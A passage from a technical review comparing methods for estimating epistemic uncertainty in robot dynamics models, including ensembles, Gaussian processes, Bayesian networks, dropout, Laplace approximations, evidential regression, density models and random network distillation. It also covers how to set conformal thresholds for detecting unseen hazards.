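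To test whether their score ignores noise, Shyam and colleagues added a state with random outcomes to a chain of states that an agent had to explore. The agent using the Jensen-Shannon divergence explored more slowly but still covered the whole chain. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) gives the same reason for using the divergence, that it is high where the model lacks information and not where the data are noisy.

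### Where the Jensen-Rényi divergence misleads

Dividing by the noise can make the score high even at a familiar state if the predicted noise is very small. If the three members at the familiar state predicted a noise variance of 0.0004 instead of 0.04, their JRD would rise from 0.079 to 1.096, almost the same as at the unseen state. Shyam and colleagues noticed this problem in deterministic environments. They move every predicted variance most of the way towards a fixed upper bound, which makes the score less sensitive to small differences in predicted noise.

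The opposite error, scoring an unseen state as familiar, is more dangerous for a detector. Suppose the members at the first unseen state still predict means of 0.2, 1.5 and 2.6, but their variances have grown to 4, as can happen away from the training data. The JRD falls from 1.098 to 0.11, close to the familiar state's 0.079, while the variance of the means stays at 0.962. Bounding the variances, as Chua and colleagues do, prevents this.

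The JRD also has a ceiling of $\ln K$, which is 1.099 for three members. The first unseen state's score is almost at this ceiling, so moving the members ten times further apart would barely raise it. In a large latent space, even small differences between members bring the score close to the ceiling. With the car's 544 latent numbers and ten members, the JRD is 2.26 out of a possible 2.30 when every pair of members differs by only a fifth of a noise standard deviation in every number. Near the ceiling, the score can still identify unfamiliar transitions, but it can hardly rank them against each other.

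Finally, the order-2 JRD can be negative. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* notes that Rényi entropy of an order above 1 gives more weight to high-probability events. If two members predict the same mean but variances of 0.04 and 4, the first member's sharp peak dominates, and the JRD is −0.09. Two identical members would score 0, so disagreement about the noise lowers the score in this case.

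### Why members diverge away from the data

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well, and training from different starting weights leads to different settings. Where there are no data, nothing in the loss makes the resulting networks' predictions agree. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, leaving out the interval from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Two ensemble members agree near the data and tend to disagree far from them.

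Large errors make the models in an ensemble disagree only if the errors differ from one model to the next. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* argues that models disagree in unexplored areas because none has trained there and all therefore make large errors. But the models may still agree, because they have a lot in common and can make similar errors.

Ensemble members usually share an architecture, so they can make similar errors on unseen states. In the earlier car example, where the training data only covers headings up to 60 degrees, three members that take the raw angle as input and extend the sine in a straight line might predict upward speeds of 1.37, 1.39 and 1.41 metres per second at 120 degrees. The true speed is 0.87, so every prediction is at least 0.50 too high, although no two differ by more than 0.04.

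The ensemble members also share training data, so they may all learn a pattern that the hazard breaks. If the Jenga tower stays up in every training run, the simplest rule that fits the data is that it always stays up, and every member may learn that rule. The second unseen state in the example could be such a case, because the value stays near 1 throughout the training data but drops suddenly to −3 there. Networks tend to fit smooth functions, so without an example of the drop, the members are unlikely to predict it or to disagree about it.

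### Epistemic collapse

Disagreement can also shrink in familiar and unfamiliar states alike. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and demonstrates it with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Each member's prediction is an average over $M$ networks, so the variance between members falls as $1/M$. At the first unseen state in the example, the variance between single networks' predictions is 0.96, but the variance between averages of 64 networks would be only 0.015.

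Kirsch trained small networks on four points from a noisy sine curve and grouped them into ten sub-ensembles of 1 to 64 networks each. Larger sub-ensembles disagreed less with each other, even far from the data. The networks within each sub-ensemble still differed, but comparing the sub-ensembles' averages does not measure those differences. Kirsch also grouped 24 image classifiers in the same way and used the disagreement between groups to distinguish photographs of house numbers from the kinds of image in the training data. Detection became slightly worse as the groups grew.

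Kirsch is concerned that a single wide network may already behave like an average over many smaller ones, which would reduce the disagreement between wide networks in an ensemble. In ensembles of ten digit classifiers, disagreement did fall as the networks became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing that the networks had never seen, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then extracted ten different sub-networks from one wide network and recovered much of the lost disagreement. This fits the explanation but, as Kirsch acknowledges, does not prove it.

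However, the AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly with width. The scores shrank for both kinds of image, but their order did not get worse. A threshold chosen for a small model can therefore miss every unfamiliar input in a larger one, while one chosen for the larger model may work well. Most of these experiments involve image classifiers, so they are a reason to check large dynamics models for collapse, but not evidence that it happens there.

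Vieira and colleagues found a more severe collapse in graph neural networks, which repeatedly combine each node's information with that of the nodes connected to it. Across eight datasets, the members of five-network ensembles barely disagreed. In classification, the ensembles assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct answers than a single network did, compared with roughly 20% in earlier work on images. Typical gains in regression were about 5%.

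A model with enough data should have little epistemic uncertainty, so low disagreement on familiar data is not a fault in itself. Results on unfamiliar inputs are more informative. When Vieira and colleagues changed the distribution of inputs, errors grew but the ensemble's gain in log-likelihood stayed below 3%. When the task was to infer traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network, the ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes peaked at the measured points. Its negative log-likelihood was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 of a baseline that made the same prediction everywhere.

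The members had not converged on the same weights. Averaging their weights into one network generally made predictions worse, which suggests that they had found different weights that implement nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues explain this by the way graph networks smooth predictions between neighbouring nodes. All members fit the training nodes, so their disagreement there is close to zero, and if it can change only a little from one node to the next, it stays small at every node well connected to the training nodes. For members that fit the training nodes exactly, they prove that

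$$\sum_v \operatorname{Var}\big[f(v)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U},$$

where $f(v)$ is the prediction at node $v$, $\rho$ limits how much predictions vary between neighbours, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least variation that still fits the training nodes, and $\lambda_U$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. The proof covers predictions at the nodes of one fixed graph, so it does not apply directly to predicting a next state. But the same reasoning suggests a risk for any architecture with a strong built-in preference for smooth predictions: the preference that helps it generalise also limits how far its members can disagree.

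### Randomised priors

One way to counter this is to build the diversity in. In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed randomised prior functions, which give member $k$ the prediction

$$\mu_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a)+\beta\,p_k(s,a).$$

Here $p_k$ is a network with fixed random weights, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Training changes only $f_k$, which learns to cancel the random part where there are data so that the sum fits the observations. Elsewhere, training doesn't force this cancellation, so the members keep some of their random differences. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the method yields exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if one also adds random noise to each member's training targets.

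Suppose the random parts add −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 at the second unseen state, and the trained parts cancel half of each. The predictions change from 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02 to 0.68, 1.05 and 1.27. Their average is still wrong by 4, but the variance of the means is 0.059, nine times its value at the familiar state, so a detector could flag the unseen state.

The false agreement returns if the trained networks extend the cancellation beyond the data. The method also depends on the engineer's choice of $\beta$. If $\beta$ is too small, the members still agree. If it is too large, familiar states become harder to fit and disagreement rises there as well.

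### How many members, and at what cost

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members, and Chua and colleagues found five sufficient in all their experiments. Seo and colleagues use ten for the car and five for the robot arm. A simple calculation shows why a handful may be enough. Suppose the predictions of $K$ members at an unseen state are independent draws from a normal distribution, and we estimate its variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations from their mean by $K-1$. The chance that the estimate is less than a tenth of the true variance is about 10% with three members, 1.8% with five and 0.04% with ten.

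Adding members makes this kind of bad luck less likely but doesn't correct an error that all members share. If the architecture and data lead every network to predict 1 when the true value is −3, disagreement will be as low with a hundred members as with three. Vieira and colleagues saw virtually the same results with ten members as with five.

Some evidence favours larger ensembles. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), which proposes a rival method, used ensembles of 32 to guide exploration and found that smaller ones performed significantly worse. This result may not carry over to detectors, because exploring agents use disagreement differently. They continually collect new data where disagreement is high, and *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) describes how the members then converge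 as data accumulate. A detector built on a fixed dataset gets no new data to correct its ensemble in this way.

The scores also depend on the number of members, so a threshold chosen for one ensemble size does not carry over to another. Going from five members to ten raises the upper bound of the JRD from 1.61 to 2.30 and the expected maximum distance between normally distributed predictions by about a third.

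Training time and memory grow in proportion to the number of members, although the members can train in parallel. Small state-based models need little of either. For models that process images, *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* points out that one network can occupy a whole graphics processor, so 32 members would need 32 processors. The separate ensemble of Seo and colleagues needs much less hardware. It uses about 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory, and their system computes a latent state and its uncertainty in under 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer. Chua and colleagues note that robots often need a decision within 0.05 seconds, so this system may still be too slow when a planner must score many candidate actions one after another.

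## Other estimators of epistemic uncertainty

Several other methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, most of them without training a full ensemble. Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks, dropout and curvature methods estimate how much the plausible functions differ at an input, as ensembles do. Density models, feature distances and random network distillation measure how rare the input is. Density models and random network distillation do not need the observed next states, while feature distances use them indirectly, through the trained network that supplies the features. The two quantities, function difference and rarity, can rank inputs differently. In the wet-chicken problem described earlier, the data were scarcest in one corner, but the hardest transitions to learn were in another.

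### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs before any data arrive. In a dynamics model, the input $x$ is a state and an action together, and each component of the state has its own GP. Given $n$ training transitions with noise variance $\sigma_w^2$, the epistemic variance at a new input $x_*$ is

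$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top\left(K+\sigma_w^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*,$$

where $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds the covariances between $x_*$ and the training inputs, and $K$ holds those among the training inputs. The first term is the variance before training, and the second is the reduction due to the data.

The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j \frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\Big).$$

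The length scale $\ell_j$ sets how far apart two inputs can be along dimension $j$ before their function values become nearly unrelated. Far from all data, the variance returns to its prior value $\sigma_f^2$. Suppose the car's model has one noise-free observation at $p_y=0.5$, a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 10 centimetres. With the other inputs held fixed, the variance is 0.22 at $p_y=0.55$ and 0.98 at $p_y=0.70$, which is inside the strip.

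*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes PILCO, an early algorithm that learns controllers from a GP dynamics model. In one simulated task, the controller had to swing up a pole attached to a cart. Learning succeeded in 94.52% of runs with the full GP and in none with only its mean prediction. Random early movements rarely reach states near the goal, so the model has to extrapolate there, and without the variance the planner treats arbitrary predictions as certain. This experiment tests the value of uncertainty for learning a controller, not for detecting hazards.

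PILCO also learned to balance a simulated unicycle, with 12 state variables and two actions, from about 30 seconds of experience. GPs suit small datasets like this one because exact training takes time proportional to $n^3$, and each predicted variance takes time proportional to $n^2$. With 100,000 transitions, $K$ alone would fill 80 gigabytes in double precision. Sparse approximations reduce the time and memory needed by summarising the data with fewer points, and *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) cites a skid-steer vehicle controller that uses one.

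A GP's length scales can also cause it to miss an unseen region. PILCO sets them by maximising the probability of the training data. Its models predict the change in state, and the car's change in position depends on its heading but not on its position. A GP fitted to the car's drives would therefore learn a very long length scale for $p_y$. With a length scale of 1 metre, the variance at $p_y=0.70$ drops from 0.98 to 0.04. This low variance is right if the motion rule still holds in the strip and wrong if the strip is icy, but it gives no sign of the hazard in either case.

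Once the kernel's settings are fixed, a GP's variance depends only on where the inputs lie. The observed outcomes affect it only through those settings, so the distinction between spread and rarity is less sharp than it first seems.

### Why exact Bayesian inference can miss unfamiliar inputs

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards weights that fit the data. The spread of predictions under this posterior is the network's epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for an ordinary network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, comes close for small networks but is slow. Variational methods are faster because they fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, though they commonly double the number of parameters.

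*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows that a Bayesian network can miss an unfamiliar input even with exact inference, not only when inference is approximate, as in these methods. Its simplest example is a model class with only two functions, which differ everywhere. A little data from anywhere identifies the right one, so the uncertainty disappears everywhere, including far from the data.

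The prior over functions decides how far the information from an observation spreads. The car's single observation at $p_y=0.5$ illustrates this if we change only the kernel:

- With the RBF kernel and a length scale of 10 centimetres, the variance at $p_y=0.70$ is 0.98.
- With a periodic kernel whose period is 20 centimetres, the two points are perfectly correlated, so the variance is 0.
- With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network that has one hidden layer, this one input and no biases, the variance is also 0. Every such network is a straight line from the origin for positive inputs, and one point fixes the line.

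Inference is exact in all three cases. Real networks have biases and more inputs, so they keep some uncertainty, but it need not reflect the data density. D'Angelo and Henning used the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network is a GP with a kernel set by its architecture. For the RBF kernel, the variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data density. They found no such relation for the ReLU kernel, whose prior variance varies with the input and whose covariance does not behave like a function of distance. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed similar patterns. Two weight priors that both fitted the data also gave very different uncertainty away from it.

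*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) includes a test on images of handwritten digits with exact inference. The highest uncertainty for a familiar digit was much higher than the lowest uncertainty for a picture of clothing. This compares two extremes, so it shows that the ranges overlap but not how often a detector would fail. Most of the paper's other experiments use one- or two-dimensional data. The paper also reports that in earlier empirical comparisons, Bayesian networks often detected unfamiliar inputs only slightly better than models with no epistemic uncertainty.

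A prior that generalises well can make detection worse. On data with a periodic structure, D'Angelo and Henning found that a periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel, but its uncertainty stayed low outside the range of the data. Low uncertainty would be right for the car's heading, since 370 degrees is the same heading as 10 degrees, but the same assumption about position would leave the strip undetected.

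### Dropout and curvature

Some methods estimate the spread from a single trained network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) interpret it as approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network several times and takes the variance of the predictions. Training pushes the random subnetworks to agree only on the training inputs.

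Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them extrapolate. Far from the data, the predictions were not sensible, but the repeated passes gave them wide error bars. The width depended on the type of unit. For a network with tanh units, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible.

This variance depends less on the amount of data than it should. For example, a model might predict $wzx$, where $z$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Fitting it by least squares to noise-free data from $y=2x$ gives $w=2$ whether there are ten observations or ten thousand. The standard deviation of the prediction at $x=3$ is 1.8 in both cases, even if all the data lie at $x=3$. Larger networks can reduce the variance by spreading a prediction over many units, but the remaining variance still depends on the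 dropout rate, which the engineer chooses.

The Laplace approximation also works with one trained network. It approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the prior variance of each weight. For one component of the next state, the epistemic variance is approximately

$$g(x_*)^\top\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_w^2}\sum_i g(x_i)g(x_i)^\top+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}I\Big)^{-1}g(x_*).$$

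The epistemic variance of a new prediction is high when changing the weights would alter that prediction without altering the training predictions. Suppose a network has two weights, the prior and noise variances are both 1, and the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (1, 0) at all 100 training inputs. A new input with the same gradient has a variance of 1/101, while one with the gradient (0, 1) keeps its prior variance of 1.

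The matrix has one row and one column per weight, so a network with a million weights would need $10^{12}$ entries. The last-layer version treats only the final layer as uncertain, which turns the problem into Bayesian linear regression on the network's last hidden features. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) proposes SCOD, which can cover all the weights but keeps only the directions in weight space that most affect the training predictions. It finds these directions in a single pass over the data. Ignoring the other directions can only raise the uncertainty estimate, so this approximation errs towards false alarms.

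At test time, SCOD needs one backward pass for each output, which means three for the car's position and heading but 544 for its latent state. Running 544 passes would be hard to fit into a control loop. Sharma and colleagues found that SCOD often matched or exceeded the AUROC of a five-member ensemble. Their tests included wine data and images for aircraft taxiing, but no dynamics model. Restricting SCOD to the network's last layers often improved detection as well as speed.

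Both versions consider only small changes around one solution, so they cannot represent a very different function that fits the data equally well. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) applies a simpler local method to robot policies that turn images and instructions into actions. It adds small random changes to the weights and measures how much the predicted actions differ. This requires no training, but tripling the size of the changes lowered the AUROC for detecting failures on a real robot from 0.750 to 0.400. Lee and Har chose the size using 20 successful and 10 failed runs, but a detector for an unseen hazard may have no failures to tune on.

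### Evidential regression

Evidential regression produces its estimate in a single forward pass. In the version that Amini, Schwarting and colleagues proposed in 2020, the network outputs a mean $\gamma$ and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Together they describe a distribution over possible means and noise variances. The aleatoric and epistemic variances are

$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

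The number $\nu$ acts as a count of the observations that support the prediction. Ideally, it is low where data are missing.

In 2022, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin criticised the method because the likelihood does not determine this count, $\nu$. For a given $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, the likelihood depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha=2$, the pairs $\nu=9,\ \beta=1.8$ and $\nu=1/9,\ \beta=0.2$ fit the data equally well, but the epistemic variance is 0.2 for the first and 1.8 for the second. An extra penalty in the training loss lowers $\nu$ where predictions are wrong, but it acts only on the training inputs. At an unseen state, the network has to extrapolate both $\nu$ and the mean, and there is no more reason to expect $\nu$ to be right than the mean. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made a related criticism of evidential classifiers, also in 2022.

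### Density models and feature distances

A density model estimates how common an input is in the training data, and the detector flags inputs with low density. For a dynamics model, the density should cover states and actions jointly, since an unusual action in a common state can still lead to a new state. A kernel density estimator places a small bump of probability on each training input and adds the bumps up. It needs no training, but every query uses all the training data, and it quickly becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. Normalising flows, which are neural networks that compute a density, need only one forward pass per query but take time to train.

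Density also depends on the choice of coordinates, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Suppose the car's headings are spread evenly around the circle, so that their density in degrees is uniform. If the model receives only the sine of the heading, the density at 82 degrees is about seven times that at 0 degrees, although the drives are the same. A low density can therefore result from the engineer's choice of coordinates as well as from a gap in the data.

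A better density model is not necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues trained normalising flows of several sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect images of other objects. The flows that fitted the faces best were not consistently the best detectors.

Feature distances avoid modelling the raw inputs. They take a hidden layer of the trained network and measure how far a new input's features are from the training features. The Mahalanobis distance,

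$$d^2 = (\phi-\bar\phi)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\bar\phi),$$

scales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. Here $\phi$ is the new input's feature vector, and $\bar\phi$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training features. It costs little more than an ordinary prediction.

A trained network may give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. In larger networks, irrelevant features also hid useful ones. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images.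 Directions that helped with one set of images made detection worse on others.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) uses a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to match its outputs on the training inputs. The squared difference between their outputs is the uncertainty score, which should be small on the training data and larger elsewhere. The method adds two forward passes per query, and both networks can be small.

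RND is closely related to ensembles, which is surprising because the random outputs it copies have nothing to do with the system's dynamics. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks that share an architecture, half the mean squared copying error of an RND model with $K$ outputs has the same probability distribution as the variance of an ensemble with $K+1$ members. This is possible because an infinitely wide ensemble's variance, like that of a GP with a fixed kernel, depends on the training inputs but not on their outcomes.

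In a small experiment with ten training points, the gap between RND and ensemble variance shrank as the networks became wider. But the proof does not cover ordinary finite networks, which learn features from the outcomes. An ensemble trained on the car's transitions could learn that wall colour has no effect on the motion. An RND model cannot learn this, so it may flag a repainted wall.

### Whether these scores answer the right question

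Li and colleagues argue that most detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution, which is what people want to know. A classifier's uncertainty measures how ambiguous the choice between known labels is, and a feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Either can be low for a new kind of object. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence if the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

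In tests of 14 image classifiers, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. But familiar photographs that contained several known objects received high uncertainty scores because more than one label was correct.

They extend the argument to epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited training data, a model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty disappears, so it can't be used to detect the unfamiliar inputs that still exist. Consistent with this argument, detection got worse as the training set grew in an experiment with a last-layer Laplace approximation.

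I think the general argument is weaker for dynamics models. A cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label for an aeroplane, whereas every state and action has a correct next state or distribution over next states. The engineer usually wants to know whether to trust the model's prediction, and uncertainty about the next state at least estimates this. If the car's model has carried the motion rule correctly into the strip, low uncertainty rightly indicates that its predictions there can be trusted, although it doesn't show whether the strip is familiar or safe. Ambiguous inputs are also less of a problem if the detector uses only the epistemic part of the variance.

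Latent world models have the same problem with features, because their encoders can discard the information needed to recognize a hazard, just as the classifier ignored the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

Whether vanishing uncertainty is a problem depends on the model class. Suppose we fit the car's upward speed as a linear function of heading, using headings from 0 to 60 degrees. At 120 degrees, the fitted line predicts 1.80 metres per second, about twice the true 0.87. With 10,000 observations and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of that prediction is only 0.005. More data would shrink the standard error without correcting the prediction, because no straight line fits the sine. If the true relationship were linear, the small standard error would be justified. A GP with an RBF kernel and a fixed, short length scale would stay uncertain at 120 degrees however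 many of these drives it was trained on.

Rarity scores have a different weakness, since unfamiliar inputs often cause no failure. Lee and Har compared several scores on 6,000 simulated robot runs under 12 sets of changed conditions. The average AUROC for predicting a failed run was 0.866 for weight perturbation, 0.736 for RND and 0.625 for a feature distance. They suggest that successful runs can also look unlike the training data. On a real robot that had to pick up a black cup after training with a green one, RND did best, at 0.948 against 0.862 for weight perturbation. That test had only 50 runs of one task, and novelty may predict failure better in such a narrow setting. Both experiments tested policies, so they show how well the scores detect failed tasks, not wrong predictions of the next state.

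### Choosing an estimator

For a few thousand transitions in a low-dimensional state, a GP is probably the best starting point, because the engineer can inspect its length scales and what they imply about unseen regions. For a large network that would take too much compute to retrain, last-layer Laplace is the easiest way to add an estimate of spread. RND can check for unfamiliar images with little compute, but it works better alongside an estimate of spread than in place of one.

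If the system needs a warning before it acts, the uncertainty score must take the proposed action as an input. A feature distance computed from the latest image alone cannot flag an unfamiliar place until the robot has reached it.

| Method | Data size | State dimension | Compute | Warning before the step? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Up to a few thousand transitions | Low | Grows as $n^3$ for training and $n^2$ per variance | Yes | Long length scales hide unseen regions |
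| Bayesian network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Small | Low | Very high for training, then one pass per sample | Yes | The prior may give low uncertainty away from the data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Any | Any | Several passes | Yes | Spread depends on the dropout rate |
| Last-layer Laplace | Any | Any, if the features keep the relevant cue | About one pass | Yes | Unseen inputs can share familiar features |
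| SCOD | Any | Low | One backward pass per output | Yes, if there is time | Considers only functions near one solution |
| Evidential regression | Large | Any | One pass | Yes | The likelihood does not determine the score |
| Density model | Must grow quickly with dimension | Low | One pass for a flow, all the data for a kernel estimator | Yes, if it includes the action | Depends on the coordinates |
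| Feature distance | Any | Any, if the features keep the relevant cue | About one pass | Only if the features include the action | Irrelevant features hide useful ones |
| Random network distillation | Any | Any | Two passes through small networks | Only if the input includes the action | Flags harmless novelty |
| Ensemble of five | Any | Any | Five times one network | Yes | Members can share an error |
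| Prediction residual | Any | Any | One pass | No | Available only after the step |

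## Setting the threshold without examples of the hazard

Whichever estimator an engineer chooses, the detector needs a threshold above which its score raises an alarm. An unseen hazard has no recordings, so the engineer can't compare detections and false alarms at different thresholds to find the best compromise, and has to set the threshold from familiar data alone. Engineers usually choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, set the threshold to achieve it, and accept whatever detection rate follows.

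### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets such a threshold from $N$ familiar trajectories that played no part in training the model. The engineer reduces each trajectory to one score, for example its highest uncertainty, and sorts the scores. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil .$$

If a new familiar trajectory is exchangeable with the $N$ calibration trajectories, meaning that every ordering of the $N+1$ trajectories is equally probable, its score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the joint ranking. It therefore exceeds the $k$-th smallest calibration score with probability $(N+1-k)/(N+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. No other assumption is needed, so the result holds for any score and any model, good or bad.

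*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 successful runs and $\alpha = 0.05$ for each of four robot tasks that resemble surgery. This gives $k = \lceil 0.95 \times 20 \rceil = 19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. A new successful run scores higher than all 19 with probability $1/20$, which is exactly $\alpha$.

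With 18 runs, $k = \lceil 0.95 \times 19 \rceil = \lceil 18.05 \rceil = 19$, but there are only 18 scores. Setting the threshold at the largest score gives a false-alarm rate of 1 in 19, or 5.3%. Only an infinite threshold, which never raises a flag, would guarantee 5%. In general, a finite threshold requires $\alpha$ to be at least $1/(N+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 familiar runs.

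Published detectors sometimes don't quite meet this limit. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims for a 10% false-alarm rate on a real robot with eight calibration runs, but the lowest rate that eight runs can guarantee is 1 in 9, or 11%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses the ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, without the $+1$, and so describes its level as approximate. With 20 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, omitting the $+1$ could select the 19th score instead of the 20th and raise the expected false-alarm rate from 4.8% to 9.5%.

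### Calibrating on whole trajectories

Seo and colleagues calibrate on trajectories because single transitions are not exchangeable. Each depends on the ones before it, so a thousand transitions from ten drives provide much less evidence than a thousand separate drives. Their procedure has two steps:

1. Score every transition in a calibration trajectory and take the $(1-\alpha_{\text{trans}})$ quantile of those scores as the trajectory's single score.
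2. Sort the $N$ trajectory scores and take the $\lceil (1-\alpha_{\text{cal}})(N+1) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat\epsilon$.

For a new familiar trajectory, this guarantees

$$\Pr\big(\text{at least a share } 1-\alpha_{\text{trans}} \text{ of its transitions score} \le \hat\epsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}} .$$

Setting $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ to zero would base the threshold on each trajectory's highest score and bound the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a trajectory. Seo and colleagues found that in practice a few noisy scores pushed this threshold too high, so the detector missed unfamiliar transitions.

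With both levels at 5%, the compromise can allow false alarms on more than 5% of all transitions. A ten-second drive of 200 transitions can contain ten false flags and still count as correct. In the worst case, every transition is flagged in the 5% of trajectories that fail the condition, and 5% of transitions are flagged in each of the others. The false-alarm rate over all transitions is then 9.75%, or about two per second for the car.

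The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The share of familiar trajectories that pass depends on the calibration set, and Seo and colleagues point out that this share follows a Beta distribution. The table applies this result to their three tasks and to those of Huang and colleagues, assuming exchangeable trajectories and no ties.

| Task | $N$ | $\alpha$ across trajectories | Score used as threshold | Familiar trajectories above it, on average | Standard deviation between calibration sets |
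|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 500 | 0.05 | 476th | 5.0% | 1.0 points |
| Simulated block stack | 100 | 0.05 | 96th | 5.0% | 2.1 points |
| Real Jenga tower | 30 | 0.10 | 28th | 9.7% | 5.2 points |
| Surgical tasks | 19 | 0.05 | 19th | 5.0% | 4.8 points |

With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance that the detector's actual false-alarm rate is above 10%. The threshold is also the highest of the 19 scores, so one odd but successful run can raise it a lot. With 99 runs, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score, and the four scores above it could be arbitrarily large without affecting it.

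### What the guarantee does not cover

Conformal calibration bounds the rate of false alarms on familiar data, but not the chance of missing an unseen hazard. If a detector that ignores its inputs and outputs random numbers is calibrated on the highest score of each trajectory, it has the same 5% bound on false alarms as the best ensemble, yet it flags hazardous trajectories no more often than familiar ones of the same length. In the earlier example of three ensemble members that agreed on a wrong prediction, the unseen state scored below the familiar one, so calibration would place the threshold above both and the detector would not flag the unseen state.

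Seo and colleagues argue that a transition scoring above the threshold can be reliably classified as out-of-distribution, because such scores are rare in familiar data. But as with rare hazards, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how often the car enters unfamiliar states, and every flag is false if it never does.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a guarantee on detection would require failed runs as well as successful ones for calibration. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) use both in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, where a robot reads industrial gauges. They calibrate one model on 45 videos of successful readings and another on 37 videos of known failures. A video counts as an anomaly if it exceeds both models' thresholds. The failure videos help the robot recognise the kinds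 of failure they contain, but there is no calibration data for anomalies.

The bound also applies to one detector at a time. Huang and colleagues calibrate a fixed camera and a wrist camera separately, each at 5%. If a robot stopped whenever either camera raised an alarm, the bound would rise to 10%.

### How much the threshold matters

Seo and colleagues tested how a wrong threshold affects the car whose training data leave out both strips. They raised and lowered the calibrated threshold by 0.3, about an eighth of the score's maximum of 2.30, and retrained the safety monitor each time. The table converts their rates, which count "safe" as positive, into shares of unsafe and safe states.

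| Threshold | Unsafe states detected | Safe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Raised by 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

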